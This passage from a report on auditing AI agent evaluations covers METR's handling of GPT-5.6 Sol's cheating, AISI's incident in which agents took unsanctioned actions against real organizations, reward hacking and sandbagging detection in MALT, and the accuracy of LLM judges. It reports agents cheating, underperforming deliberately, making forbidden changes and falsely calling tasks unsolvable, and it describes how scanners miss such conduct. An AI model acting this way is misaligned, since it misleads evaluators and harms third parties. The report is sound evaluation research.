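CAISI suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and having a judge automatically mark them as failures when they are common. Cheating was so rare in CAISI's data that the choice between these methods would barely affect most of its scores, but it greatly affected the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR usually measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and METR estimates the horizon from the agent's successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and it gave three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

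| Treatment of runs labelled as cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both use the same runs. Each way of handling the runs with cheating depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have solved the task honestly, but an able agent may cheat because it is quicker. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it may have been unable to do. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful to METR for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval for that estimate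 extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The estimate depends as much on which runs METR labelled as cheating as on how it scored them. The 11.3-hour figure is too high if METR missed some cheating and too low if it labelled some honest runs as cheating. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. But it also says it marks "cheating attempts" as failures, so it is unclear how it would score an agent that tried to cheat, failed, and then solved the task properly.

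In its post, METR does not say how many runs it labelled, whether people or models labelled them, or whether anyone checked the labels. For GPT-4o, METR reported how many failures it reviewed and said that trained people annotated them, even though the headline score did not depend on that review. Sol's score depends heavily on the labels, but readers know much less about them. The confidence intervals don't obviously help, because an interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty about the agent's performance assuming the labels are correct.

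METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the most capable existing models at software and research work, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends fairly little on the test METR had just run. The 11.3-hour estimate uses METR's usual rule for handling cheating, and anyone who quotes it should at least add that the estimate rises above 270 hours under the opposite rule.

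### Conduct that the score does not register

In the cases so far, transcripts raised doubts about whether a score measured ability. Transcripts can also show that an agent did something its users would not accept, even when its score is accurate. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On many benchmarks, an agent that does this gets a zero, the same score as an agent that declines to answer.

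Kirgis and colleagues tried to measure this kind of difference. From the 25 sound airline tasks, they took 13 in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy, and used an LLM judge to find cases where the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The exact ratio is uncertain with only 13 tasks, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know about the difference.

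A more serious case occurred at AISI itself. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a routine cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI then reviewed all the runs with automated scanning and manual expert analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

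The first sign of the incident was network traffic, which was recorded separately from the transcripts. Transcript review then established how many runs were involved. A pass or fail on the cybersecurity challenge would not have revealed the incident, and if AISI had depended on someone choosing to read the right transcripts, it might have learned of it later or not at all.

### Whether better tests would be enough

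One objection is that evaluators should respond to cases like these by putting their effort into building better tests. Kirgis and colleagues agree that, in theory, a score needs no further support if the tasks are sound, the environment has no loopholes and the grader is accurate. But they reply that even careful designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks get longer and agents more capable.

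The objection fits some of the evidence well. Someone who compared the 50 official airline answers with the airline's policy could have found several of the faults before any agent took the test. Reading the scaffold's instructions would have exposed the leaked examples. CAISI responded to its own findings largely by improving its tests, which should leave less cheating to look for.

It fits the results for B4 and Sol much less well. B4's refusals came from the model, and eight other models given the same tasks did not refuse on that scale. METR tested Sol on an existing set of tasks and found more cheating than with any earlier public model. A test that works reasonably well for one generation of models may therefore stop working for the next, and its designers will usually find this out from the transcripts.

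Another version of the objection is that an evaluator with a fixed budget could skip the review and pay for more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues answer that reading a small set of transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs, since a judge processes each transcript only a few times. I think the stronger reason is that extra runs reduce random error but not systematic error.

 Another thousand attempts by B4 would have brought another few hundred refusals, and a faulty airline task stays faulty however often agents take it.

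Reviewing transcripts costs money, but not always much. AISI paid about £30 to search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would have cost around £2,100 for each kind of statement, and probably less, because the 90 were failed attempts that had used their whole token budget. Transcripts of many millions of tokens would cost far more to search. These figures also exclude the hours people spend checking the output.

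Separate tests for dangerous or costly behaviour are useful, and defenders of outcome scores can also propose them so that capability tests need only measure capability. But the incident at AISI happened during an ordinary capability evaluation, where an agent can do harm whether or not the evaluator meant to test for it.

Kirgis and colleagues' claim that log analysis is "necessary" for credible evaluation is well supported for long tasks in open environments. It seems too strong for a short test in a sealed environment, where an agent can hardly produce the right answer without doing the work. Much of what AISI learned about B4 also came from message counts and tool counts, which require very little reading.

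### Reviews that changed nothing

These examples do not show how often a review changes a result, because reviews that find problems are more likely to be written up. An evaluator who reads 200 transcripts and finds the score sound may not mention the reading at all. Kirgis and colleagues drew their catalogue of problems from published reports and from transcripts they had read themselves, so it shows which kinds of problems occur but not how often.

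Many of the people who publish on this subject also have a stake in it. AISI helped build Inspect Scout, and staff of Transluce, which makes Docent, and Meridian Labs, which worked on Inspect Scout, co-wrote the paper by Kirgis and colleagues. Such organizations have more reason to publicize a review that found something than one that found nothing, but this is no reason to doubt the individual findings, most of which others could check.

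Evaluators sometimes publish reassuring results, usually alongside alarming ones. AISI checked whether any model in its 6,390 transcripts had solved a task suspiciously fast, which might have meant a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found no such case. CAISI searched for agents that had copied the official fix from a code repository's history and found none. According to TNW's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI has also said that no cheating has so far escaped the manual checks behind its published results. This last claim is hard to assess because AISI would not know about any cheating that its checks had missed.

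AISI recommends that evaluators routinely report the results of transcript checks and that readers come to expect them. If evaluators did this even when they found no problems, readers could estimate how often an unexamined score is wrong. For now, if a score comes with no mention of transcripts, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator read some and found no problems or did not read any.

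## How accurate automated reviewers are when checked against people

Outsiders cannot tell how accurate METR's cheating labels for GPT-5.6 Sol are. An evaluator can measure a scanner's accuracy with a validation study, by having people label some of the same transcripts and comparing the two sets of labels. In published validation studies, results have ranged from nearly perfect to hardly better than a scanner that passes every run. Much of the difference seems to come from what the scanner had to decide.

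### How a validation study works

Dubois and colleagues break log analysis into seven steps. The evaluator states the purpose, organizes the logs in a database, explores them, narrows the question to something observable, builds a scanner, validates it and then uses the results. Validation, the sixth step, can't make up for a vague question in the fourth. If the question is whether the agent "struggled", two careful readers may label the same transcript differently, and no scanner can match both.

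The evaluator runs the scanner and then chooses transcripts for people to label. When a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 100 will usually contain one case or none, which is too few to test how well the scanner detects it. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a stratified sample, in which the evaluator divides the transcripts into groups and takes some from each. The groups should cover passes and failures, every label the scanner can give, the cases where its confidence was lowest, and transcripts it did not flag.

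People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the scanner's output or knowing what result the researcher expects. Someone who opens a transcript already marked "refusal" may read an ambiguous sentence as a refusal. One careful person is enough to label plain facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but matters of judgement need several people, and the evaluator should report how often they agreed. The evaluator has to repeat this whole check after changing the model behind the scanner, since another model may apply the same instructions differently.

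The comparison yields a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really show the behaviour. Recall is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of transcripts without it that the scanner leaves alone. It is easy to do well on one measure alone, since a scanner that flags everything has perfect recall. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a way that punishes a low value of either:

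F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%, F1 is 0.64, below their ordinary average of 0.70.

### A refusal scanner with almost no errors

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the procedure with their refusal scanner, which began as a search for three words and became an LLM judge with four categories. They tried the judge on ten transcripts, then twenty, and noticed that it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified the context in its prompt. One researcher then labelled a validation set alone, because the team considered refusals relatively objective. On 400 samples, the judge scored an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent refused and chose the correct category 99.0% of the time.

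The second figure means four wrong labels in 400. If the first is an ordinary F1 for refusals, it means exactly one mistake, because two would lower the score to 0.997 at best. In that case, the judge also correctly identified at least 200 refusals, so refusals made up at least half the sample. That is a sensible way to build a validation set, but most evaluations contain far fewer refusals, so the judge would see many more non-refusals that it could mislabel as refusals.

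It is unclear which model the score is for. Dubois and colleagues write that they validated GPT-5 as the scanner, but in the next sentence they credit the result to Sonnet 4. One of the names may be a mistake, or the two models may have had different roles. Their own rule is that a new model needs a new validation, so a reader can't safely apply the result to either.

The size of the labeled set is also puzzling. They say they chose to label 25% of their dataset, but 400 is not a quarter of the 1,247 transcripts in their database or of the 400 runs in the evaluation they describe. It is a quarter of 1,600, so the dataset may have been 400 runs for each of four models, but this is a guess.

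While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents abandoned the task and claimed that nobody could solve it. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and compared the scanner with the validation set again, but they report no new score. A revised scanner needs to be tested on fresh transcripts, because its designers have already seen where the old one went wrong. The human labels may also need revising, since some transcripts count as refusals only under the new definition.

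These gaps make the exact score hard to use, but they are no reason to think the scanner works badly. When agents refuse, they usually do so in plain words, and a capable model should be good at recognizing such refusals.

### Cheating and deliberate underperformance

METR's *MALT* (2025) tests scanners on behaviour that is harder to recognize. MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) is a set of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models attempting software and research tasks. It focuses on reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by a method the task does not allow, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately performs worse than it could.

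People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 clean and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. The behaviour was unprompted in only 171 of the 1,676. METR produced the rest by instructing models to misbehave, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all the sandbagging. The model often mentioned in its chain of thought that the user had told it to do this, which would have made detection trivial, so METR had another model delete those remarks. METR's staff checked a hundred edited transcripts and found no wrong edits.

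METR measured its scanners by AUROC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen real case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best scanners reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When METR set the threshold so that 5% of clean transcripts raised a false alarm, the best scanners caught 80% to 90% of the real cases.

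Such a scanner is useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but its flags are a poor substitute for reading them. Suppose 100 transcripts in a set of 10,000 contain cheating, and a scanner catches 85% of them but also flags 5% of the clean transcripts. It flags 85 real cases and 495 clean transcripts, so people have 580 transcripts to read, and it misses 15 cases. METR likewise considers these scanners useful when people have time to check false alarms, and sees much room for improvement when they don't.

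Access to the chain of thought helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because cheating leaves traces in the agent's code, while many kinds of sandbagging never show in its output. An evaluator who can't see the chain of thought will probably do worse than 0.91. METR also found that rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages barely affected the results.

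METR warns that good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. The prompted cases are often obvious, the natural ones are few, and the set contains no natural case of severe sandbagging. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for keywords and using some automated classification, and people then confirmed the results. Any cheating that all of these methods missed is not among the known cases, so the measured recall does not reflect it.

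METR presumes that the other 8,229 transcripts are clean, but nobody thoroughly checked them. It expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, or around 490 transcripts, which is nearly three times the number of natural cases that people confirmed. METR left all 8,229 out when it scored the scanners. Anyone who used the whole set as a reference would count some correct detections as false alarms.

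### Judging whether the agent succeeded

Judging whether an agent succeeded is more involved than recognizing one kind of event, such as a refusal. The judge has to work out what the task required and compare that with everything the agent did. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLM judges on this question. Six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks on websites, such as finding a product and making an offer for it.

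The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the real successes and made the agents look much less capable than they were. An earlier study had reported 80.6% accuracy for a judge by treating one benchmark's rules as the truth. That method counts a judge as wrong whenever it correctly passes an attempt that the rules reject, which is a good reason to use people as the reference.

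The experts also recorded whether the agent did anything unnecessary that could have side effects. On this question, a judge based on the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of about 7%, compared with more than 60% on whether the agent succeeded. A validation result therefore applies only to the question and model tested. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate current judges are.

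*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) includes a much newer judge. Im ran two agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Tau2-bench is a successor to the customer-service benchmark in which Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks. In many of the tasks Im used, the agent should refuse the customer's request. In one, the agent cancels a reservation even though company policy does not allow it, but the conversation ends politely and the judge passes it.

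The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2% of the conversations. Nearly all the disagreements came from the judge passing conversations that the benchmark failed, which it did for 929 of 1,007. To find out which was right, two people independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automated verdict or the official answers. Im deliberately included many conversations on which the automated methods disagreed, and weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations.

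By these estimates, the judge was right about whether the agent handled the task correctly in 58.4% of conversations, compared with 56.8% for a rule that passed everything and 81.8% for the benchmark's scoring. Conversations that the judge passed but people failed made up 39.9% of the total, and those that it failed but people passed made up only 1.8%.

Im then gave three judges the full transcripts of the 120 conversations, with and without the company's policy document. People had found that the agent made a forbidden change to the database in 11 conversations and did everything correctly in 55.

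| Method | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |

Using a stronger model as the judge helped, but giving it the policy document made it mark most of the correct conversations as failures. Reporting only that this judge caught every forbidden change would therefore mislead readers.

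The simple rule in the last row uses no model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. The comparison slightly favors the rule, which takes the first fact from the benchmark's answer key. The rule also cannot tell whether the agent changed the right thing. Still, such a check is worth running alongside a judge when the evaluator can specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

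The exact numbers may not be reliable, because there were only eleven forbidden changes, all the judges came from OpenAI, and the two annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company. But Im cites another study on the same benchmark with a similar result. In that study of 9,876 transcripts (Advani, 2026), judges identified failed conversations with an AUROC of at most 0.65, far below the MALT results.

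The most likely explanation for the gap between these results and the refusal scanner's is that forbidden cancellations are harder to notice than refusals. A refusal appears in the agent's own words. To catch a forbidden cancellation, the judge has to realize that a necessary condition was never met, and nothing in a friendly conversation draws attention to this.

### Repeating a verdict does not make it right

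GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same conversation twice. Pilditch and colleagues warned that such consistency does not prove the verdicts are correct. Im also cites a large evaluation by Norman and colleagues (2026), in which judges repeated their own verdicts at a rate above 0.95 but were still systematically biased.

In Im's experiment, the judge disagreed with the benchmark in almost 44% of conversations. The two verdicts differed in only about 2%, so taking a majority over more runs could have corrected very little. Repeated runs are more useful where the verdicts vary a lot.

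A statistical model can also fit well when the ratings are inaccurate. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) combined ratings from six judges in a model that allowed for how strictly each judge used the scale, and the model fitted well by the usual technical checks. The researchers then had the judges rate short answers already known to be correct. The judges gave these a high rating only 73.3% of the time when they couldn't see the official answer, compared with 97.5% when they could.

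### Where the errors come from

Long inputs are often suspected of making automated reviewers less accurate. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners often struggle with them, particularly when counting, and cite earlier research in which models overlooked material in the middle of a long text. They recommend splitting transcripts into smaller parts. They consider it an open question how quickly reliability falls with length.

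Length doesn't explain the errors in Im's study. The main experiment cut the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled conversations. When Im restored the full text, GPT-4.1-mini still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. But the longest of these transcripts had only about 26,000 characters, a few thousand words, so the test doesn't show how accurate the reviewer would be on transcripts of a million tokens.

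Shortening the input did cause errors elsewhere in the experiment. In some runs, a model checked each change to the database before the agent made it. The software showed this checker only the latest messages and cut each one at 800 characters. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a message, so the checker never saw it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status. A stronger model would have been missing the same text, so an evaluator needs to know what a reviewer received before blaming the model for a mistake.

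A correct final answer can also lead judges to overlook defects earlier in the transcript. Im cites a study by Mohammadi (2026) in which judges found only 45% of the defects in a transcript when the agent's final answer was correct. This matters for evaluators who look for misconduct in successful runs.

Dubois and colleagues have also seen the opposite error, in which a scanner claims that a transcript contains material that clearly isn't there. They recommend making the scanner cite the relevant passage, which in their experience reduces such claims, but they don't give error rates with and without citations.

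Judges may also favour models like themselves. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which models preferred their own output or that of similar models, and they advise evaluators to measure this bias in their own data because it varies. It is unclear how much the bias affected Im's results, since OpenAI made both the agents and the judges. It is also unclear how much it contributed to Sol's charitable reading of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator could test for the bias by having people label transcripts from several developers' models and comparing the judge's errors across developers.

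The best-documented weakness of automated judges is that their ratings change with the prompt and with whatever else they are shown. Guerra and colleagues had a model answer a question, read what six other "people" thought, and answer again. Judges then rated the second answer twice, once on its own and once with the opinions visible. Seeing the opinions changed the ratings even though the answer was identical. It made the opinions' influence on answer quality look larger with some judges and smaller with others, so no single correction would work for all of them. The answers were only one to three sentences long, but transcripts from groups of agents are full of other agents' opinions, and it would be surprising if these had no effect on ratings.

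Extra information can make a judge less sensitive. Lù and colleagues varied what their GPT-4o mini judge saw of the final web page. It caught 31.9% of the attempts with side effects when given both a screenshot and a text version of the page, and 76.4% when given neither. Precision stayed around 7%, so the judge given neither flagged far more attempts, but its flags were no more reliable.

Two models can also err in opposite directions on the same question. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations. One measure was how many of an agent's confirmation requests were necessary. In one set of retail conversations, GPT-4.1's average score on this measure was about twice the human average, and GPT-5's was about half.

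In the telecom conversations, human scores on the two safety measures were three to six times as high as either judge's, which Singh and colleagues interpret as people recording far more safety events. All three researchers work for Sprinklr, a company that sells customer-service software. They compared average scores rather than scores for individual conversations, so their results are better evidence that the judges differed from people than of how often the judges were wrong.

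### Summaries need a different test

All the accuracy figures so far concern labels or ratings. A free-text summary has no fixed list of possible answers, so an evaluator can't simply count how often it matches a person's. A summary can make unsupported claims or omit something important, and each error needs its own check. A person can find unsupported claims by looking up each one in the transcript. Finding omissions takes much longer and requires someone to read the transcript and write down what matters before opening the summary.

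A model that scores well as a judge doesn't necessarily describe transcripts well. It may reliably recognize refusals but describe the reasons for them badly, or leave out something more serious that happened twenty steps later. Im mentions a dataset called Counsel (Pisupati and colleagues, 2026), in which people labelled the written critiques that judges produced. This comes closer to testing descriptions, although a critique of one agent's work is usually narrower than an account of what happened across many transcripts.

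Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, describe Brain Researcher, a system that helps AI agents analyse brain-imaging data and cite evidence for their claims. They counted a claim as grounded only if the cited evidence existed and supported it. On a set of 50 questions, the system raised the share of grounded claims from 4.6% to 22.0%. Three LLM judges then assessed 444 failed citations. A majority of the judges found that the source was real but off-topic in 65% of cases and that it gave only partial support in 28%. A majority never found that a source was fabricated.

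These percentages come from citations of scientific evidence that other models judged, so they don't transfer to transcripts. The pattern is still a useful warning, because a person who checks only that a quoted passage exists will catch invented quotes but may miss the more common fault, a real passage that doesn't support the claim.

A summary can also accurately reflect a record that is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' projects, an agent tested a hypothesis about brain connections in schizophrenia by running the analysis in many ways. It counted every statistically significant result as support, even when the effect ran in the opposite direction, so nearly every version of the analysis seemed to favour the hypothesis. The system's automated review missed the error. A human reviewer found it by inspecting the code, the outputs and a plot of the results. After the correction, only 12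 of 24 distinct comparisons supported the hypothesis.

An accurate summary of the agent's first results would have reported near-universal support. This was a single error, so we can't tell from it how often automated review misses such things. In response, the researchers added a permanent check that compares the direction of each result with the hypothesis. Automated review may now be quite good at catching this particular mistake, but a person had to discover that the check was needed.

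### How far people agree

All these studies compare automated reviewers with human labels, but people also make mistakes and often disagree. In *AgentRewardBench*, a second expert labelled some of the attempts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. If two experts differ on about a tenth of cases, an automated judge that agrees with one of them 90% of the time may be about as good as the other expert.

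Im's two annotators agreed in 84.2% of conversations on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, in 75.0% on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone, and in only 65.0% on whether it had followed company policy. They then met, settled on a clearer definition and labelled the policy question again, which raised agreement to 74.2%. Most of that gain may be due to chance, because both annotators had started to call more conversations compliant, and two people who give the same answer most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.32 before the meeting and 0.31 after it.

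No automated method did well on policy either. The four that Im ran on the whole set matched the final human labels in 59.5% to 67.2% of conversations, while calling every conversation compliant would have matched them in 68.8%. Ranking judges on a question like this makes little sense until people can answer it more consistently.

Trained annotators can disagree even on a count. Singh and colleagues had three of them count how many turns an agent needed to recover from a speech-recognition error. For one set of about 40 telecom conversations, their averages were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns. All three had the same written definitions, which probably left too much to interpretation. Their counts for individual conversations must have differed by at least as much on average, because differences in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

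This kind of reading is also slow. Singh and colleagues report 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a working day. At that pace, one person needs about 16 to 24 working days to read all 242, and adding a second annotator doubles the hours of work. These conversations are also short compared with the transcripts of a long agent run.

Human reviewers also depend on what the software shows them. While preparing the material for the annotators, Im found that the software cut off long tool results, the same kind of fault that had misled the automated checker. Im fixed it before the labelling began. Otherwise, two careful annotators might have agreed on wrong answers because neither could see the missing text.

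However, disagreement between people does not account for the judges' errors. Im's annotators initially differed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations, and they settled those labels in a meeting with written reasons. When Im repeated the analysis using only the labels they had agreed on independently, ten of the forbidden changes remained. GPT-4.1-mini had passed all ten, both with and without the policy document.

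## What a partly read set of transcripts can prove

Suppose a scanner has searched 10,000 transcripts and people have read a few hundred of them. The claims the evaluator can make about all 10,000 depend on how people chose which ones to read, and different claims need different evidence.

One confirmed passage is enough to show that a behaviour occurred at least once, if the transcript is reliable. Evaluators need a random sample to estimate a rate, because otherwise the transcripts they read may differ from the rest. To claim that a behaviour is absent, they also need to know the search's recall (the share of real cases it finds), because a search that cannot detect the behaviour will find no cases however many transcripts it covers.

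METR randomly sampled 30 agents to estimate how far one coordinating agent's influence reached. Nine of them (30%) had received assignments that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Because the sample was small, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 15% to 49%, or about 180 to 590 of 1,200 agents. Even at the low end, if the tracing was right, the coordinator reached far more than a handful of agents.

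### When nobody finds a case

Suppose people read n randomly chosen transcripts and find no cases. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of all transcripts, each one is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had more than 30 patients. If 300 transcripts are read and all are clean, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 cases in a set of 10,000.

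The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided interval used for the coordinator allows 2.5% on each side, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% after 300 clean readings. Either convention is reasonable if the evaluator says which one they used.

Readers can easily mistake the bound for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulatory guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. This can make an effect look more common than it is. Similarly, an evaluator who reads 50 clean transcripts and reports a bound of 6% has no evidence that the problem occurs in 6% of transcripts. The bound is that high because the sample is small.

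The bound is tighter when people read much of a small set. *Missing data as data* makes the general point that a count of zero is stronger evidence of absence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If people read 300 of 600 transcripts and find nothing, they can rule out five or more cases in the set, whereas under the ordinary rule there could still be six.

One of METR's findings shows how little a small sample can rule out. The investigators saw no agent conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, but they had scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. Even if the sample was random and the scan missed nothing, finding no cases in 30 transcripts would not rule out a rate as high as about 10%, and finding none in ten would not rule out a rate as high as 26%. The finding that agents often recognized the attack as unintended is much safer,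 because it needs only positive examples.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says any claim that a treatment caused no harm should be judged by how thorough the detection methods were, and by how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number studied. If a reader's recall is r, meaning they detect a share r of the cases in the n transcripts they read, the upper bound on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/(r × n). With 50% recall and 300 apparently clean transcripts, the bound is 2%. If the recall is unknown, the bound can't be calculated.

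A scanner that processes every transcript removes sampling error, but it can still miss cases. If it has recall r and misses each case independently, it misses all k cases with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. At 50% recall, the chance of missing all five of five cases is about 3%, so finding none would seem to rule out five or more, even in a set of 10,000 transcripts.

That conclusion depends heavily on the misses being independent, and they often aren't. METR's early deception sweep missed all the falsified tool calls, however well it detected other kinds of deception.

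### Reading transcripts that the scanner passed

The transcripts a scanner flags should contain most of the cases, but people who read them can learn much more by also reading a random sample of the rest.

Suppose a scanner flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts. People read all 300 and confirm 240. They then read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find two more cases. Two in 500 is 0.4%, which corresponds to about 39 cases among the 9,700.

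| Group | Transcripts | Read by people | Cases found | Estimated cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 300 | 240 | 240 | None (all read) |
| Unflagged | 9,700 | 500 | 2 | 39 | 5 to 139 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 242 | 279 | 245 to 379 |

The range comes from the exact interval for two cases in 500, which is 0.05% to 1.44%. It assumes that people judged every transcript correctly.

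If they had read only the flagged transcripts, they could have correctly reported 240 confirmed cases and a precision of 80%. But they would have had no evidence about the other 9,700 transcripts, so the total could have been anything from 240 to 9,940. The second sample supplies an upper limit on the total and an estimate of the scanner's recall. The scanner found 240 of about 279 cases, or 86%, though the range of possible totals allows a recall anywhere from 63% to 98%.

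The 800 readings would have been less informative if people had drawn all the transcripts at random. They would have expected to find about 22 cases, which gives a range of roughly 173 to 413 cases for the whole set. Reading every flagged transcript removes the uncertainty about the group that contains most of the cases.

The estimate for the unflagged group still depends on very few transcripts. Each case found there represents 19.4 cases in the full group, so a single misreading changes the total by about 19. It makes sense to have a second person check the two transcripts counted as cases, and some of the apparently clean ones, before spending more time on the 240 confirmed flags. If the 500 readings had turned up no cases, the rule of three would still have given an upper limit of about 58 missed cases.

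An evaluator can divide the set in other ways, as long as people read some transcripts from every group and the final calculation weights each group by its share of the full set. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. Suppose people read 100 crisis conversations and 100 others, and find bad advice in 20 of the crisis conversations and two of the others. The raw rate is 22 in 200, or 11%, but the correct estimate for the full set is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%.

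### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

When nobody reads the flagged transcripts, the evaluator has only the judge's labels and its error rates from a validation study. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that evaluators usually report the raw share of items a judge marked, without an interval. This share is biased, but evaluators can correct it if they know the judge's error rates.

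Flags come from two sources. If the prevalence is π, the judge correctly flags a share π × sensitivity of all transcripts. It also wrongly flags a share (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). Therefore

flagged rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 3% of transcripts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated prevalence is 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. In a set of 10,000 transcripts, that is about 114 cases. The judge would catch about 102 of them, so roughly two-thirds of its 300 flags would be false. The previous example also had 300 flags, but an estimated 279 cases.

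The answer changes a lot with small changes in specificity. The following table keeps the flagged rate at 3% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Cases in 10,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.980 | 1.1% | 114 | 66% |
| 0.990 | 2.2% | 225 | 33% |
| 0.995 | 2.8% | 279 | 16% |

If specificity is below 0.970, the formula gives a negative prevalence, meaning the judge flagged fewer transcripts than its assumed false positive rate would produce even if there were no cases. This happens either by chance or because the assumed rate is wrong. Sensitivity matters much less in this example, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

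Evaluators never know the specificity exactly. If people label 200 clean transcripts and the judge wrongly flags four, its measured specificity is 0.98, but the exact confidence interval runs from about 0.950 to 0.995. Across that interval, the estimated prevalence ranges from 0% to 2.8%. If the evaluator treats 0.98 as exact and allows only for chance variation in the 300 flags, the range is 0.8% to 1.5%, which is much too narrow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore constructs intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test data and the calibration data, meaning the items that both people and the judge have labelled.

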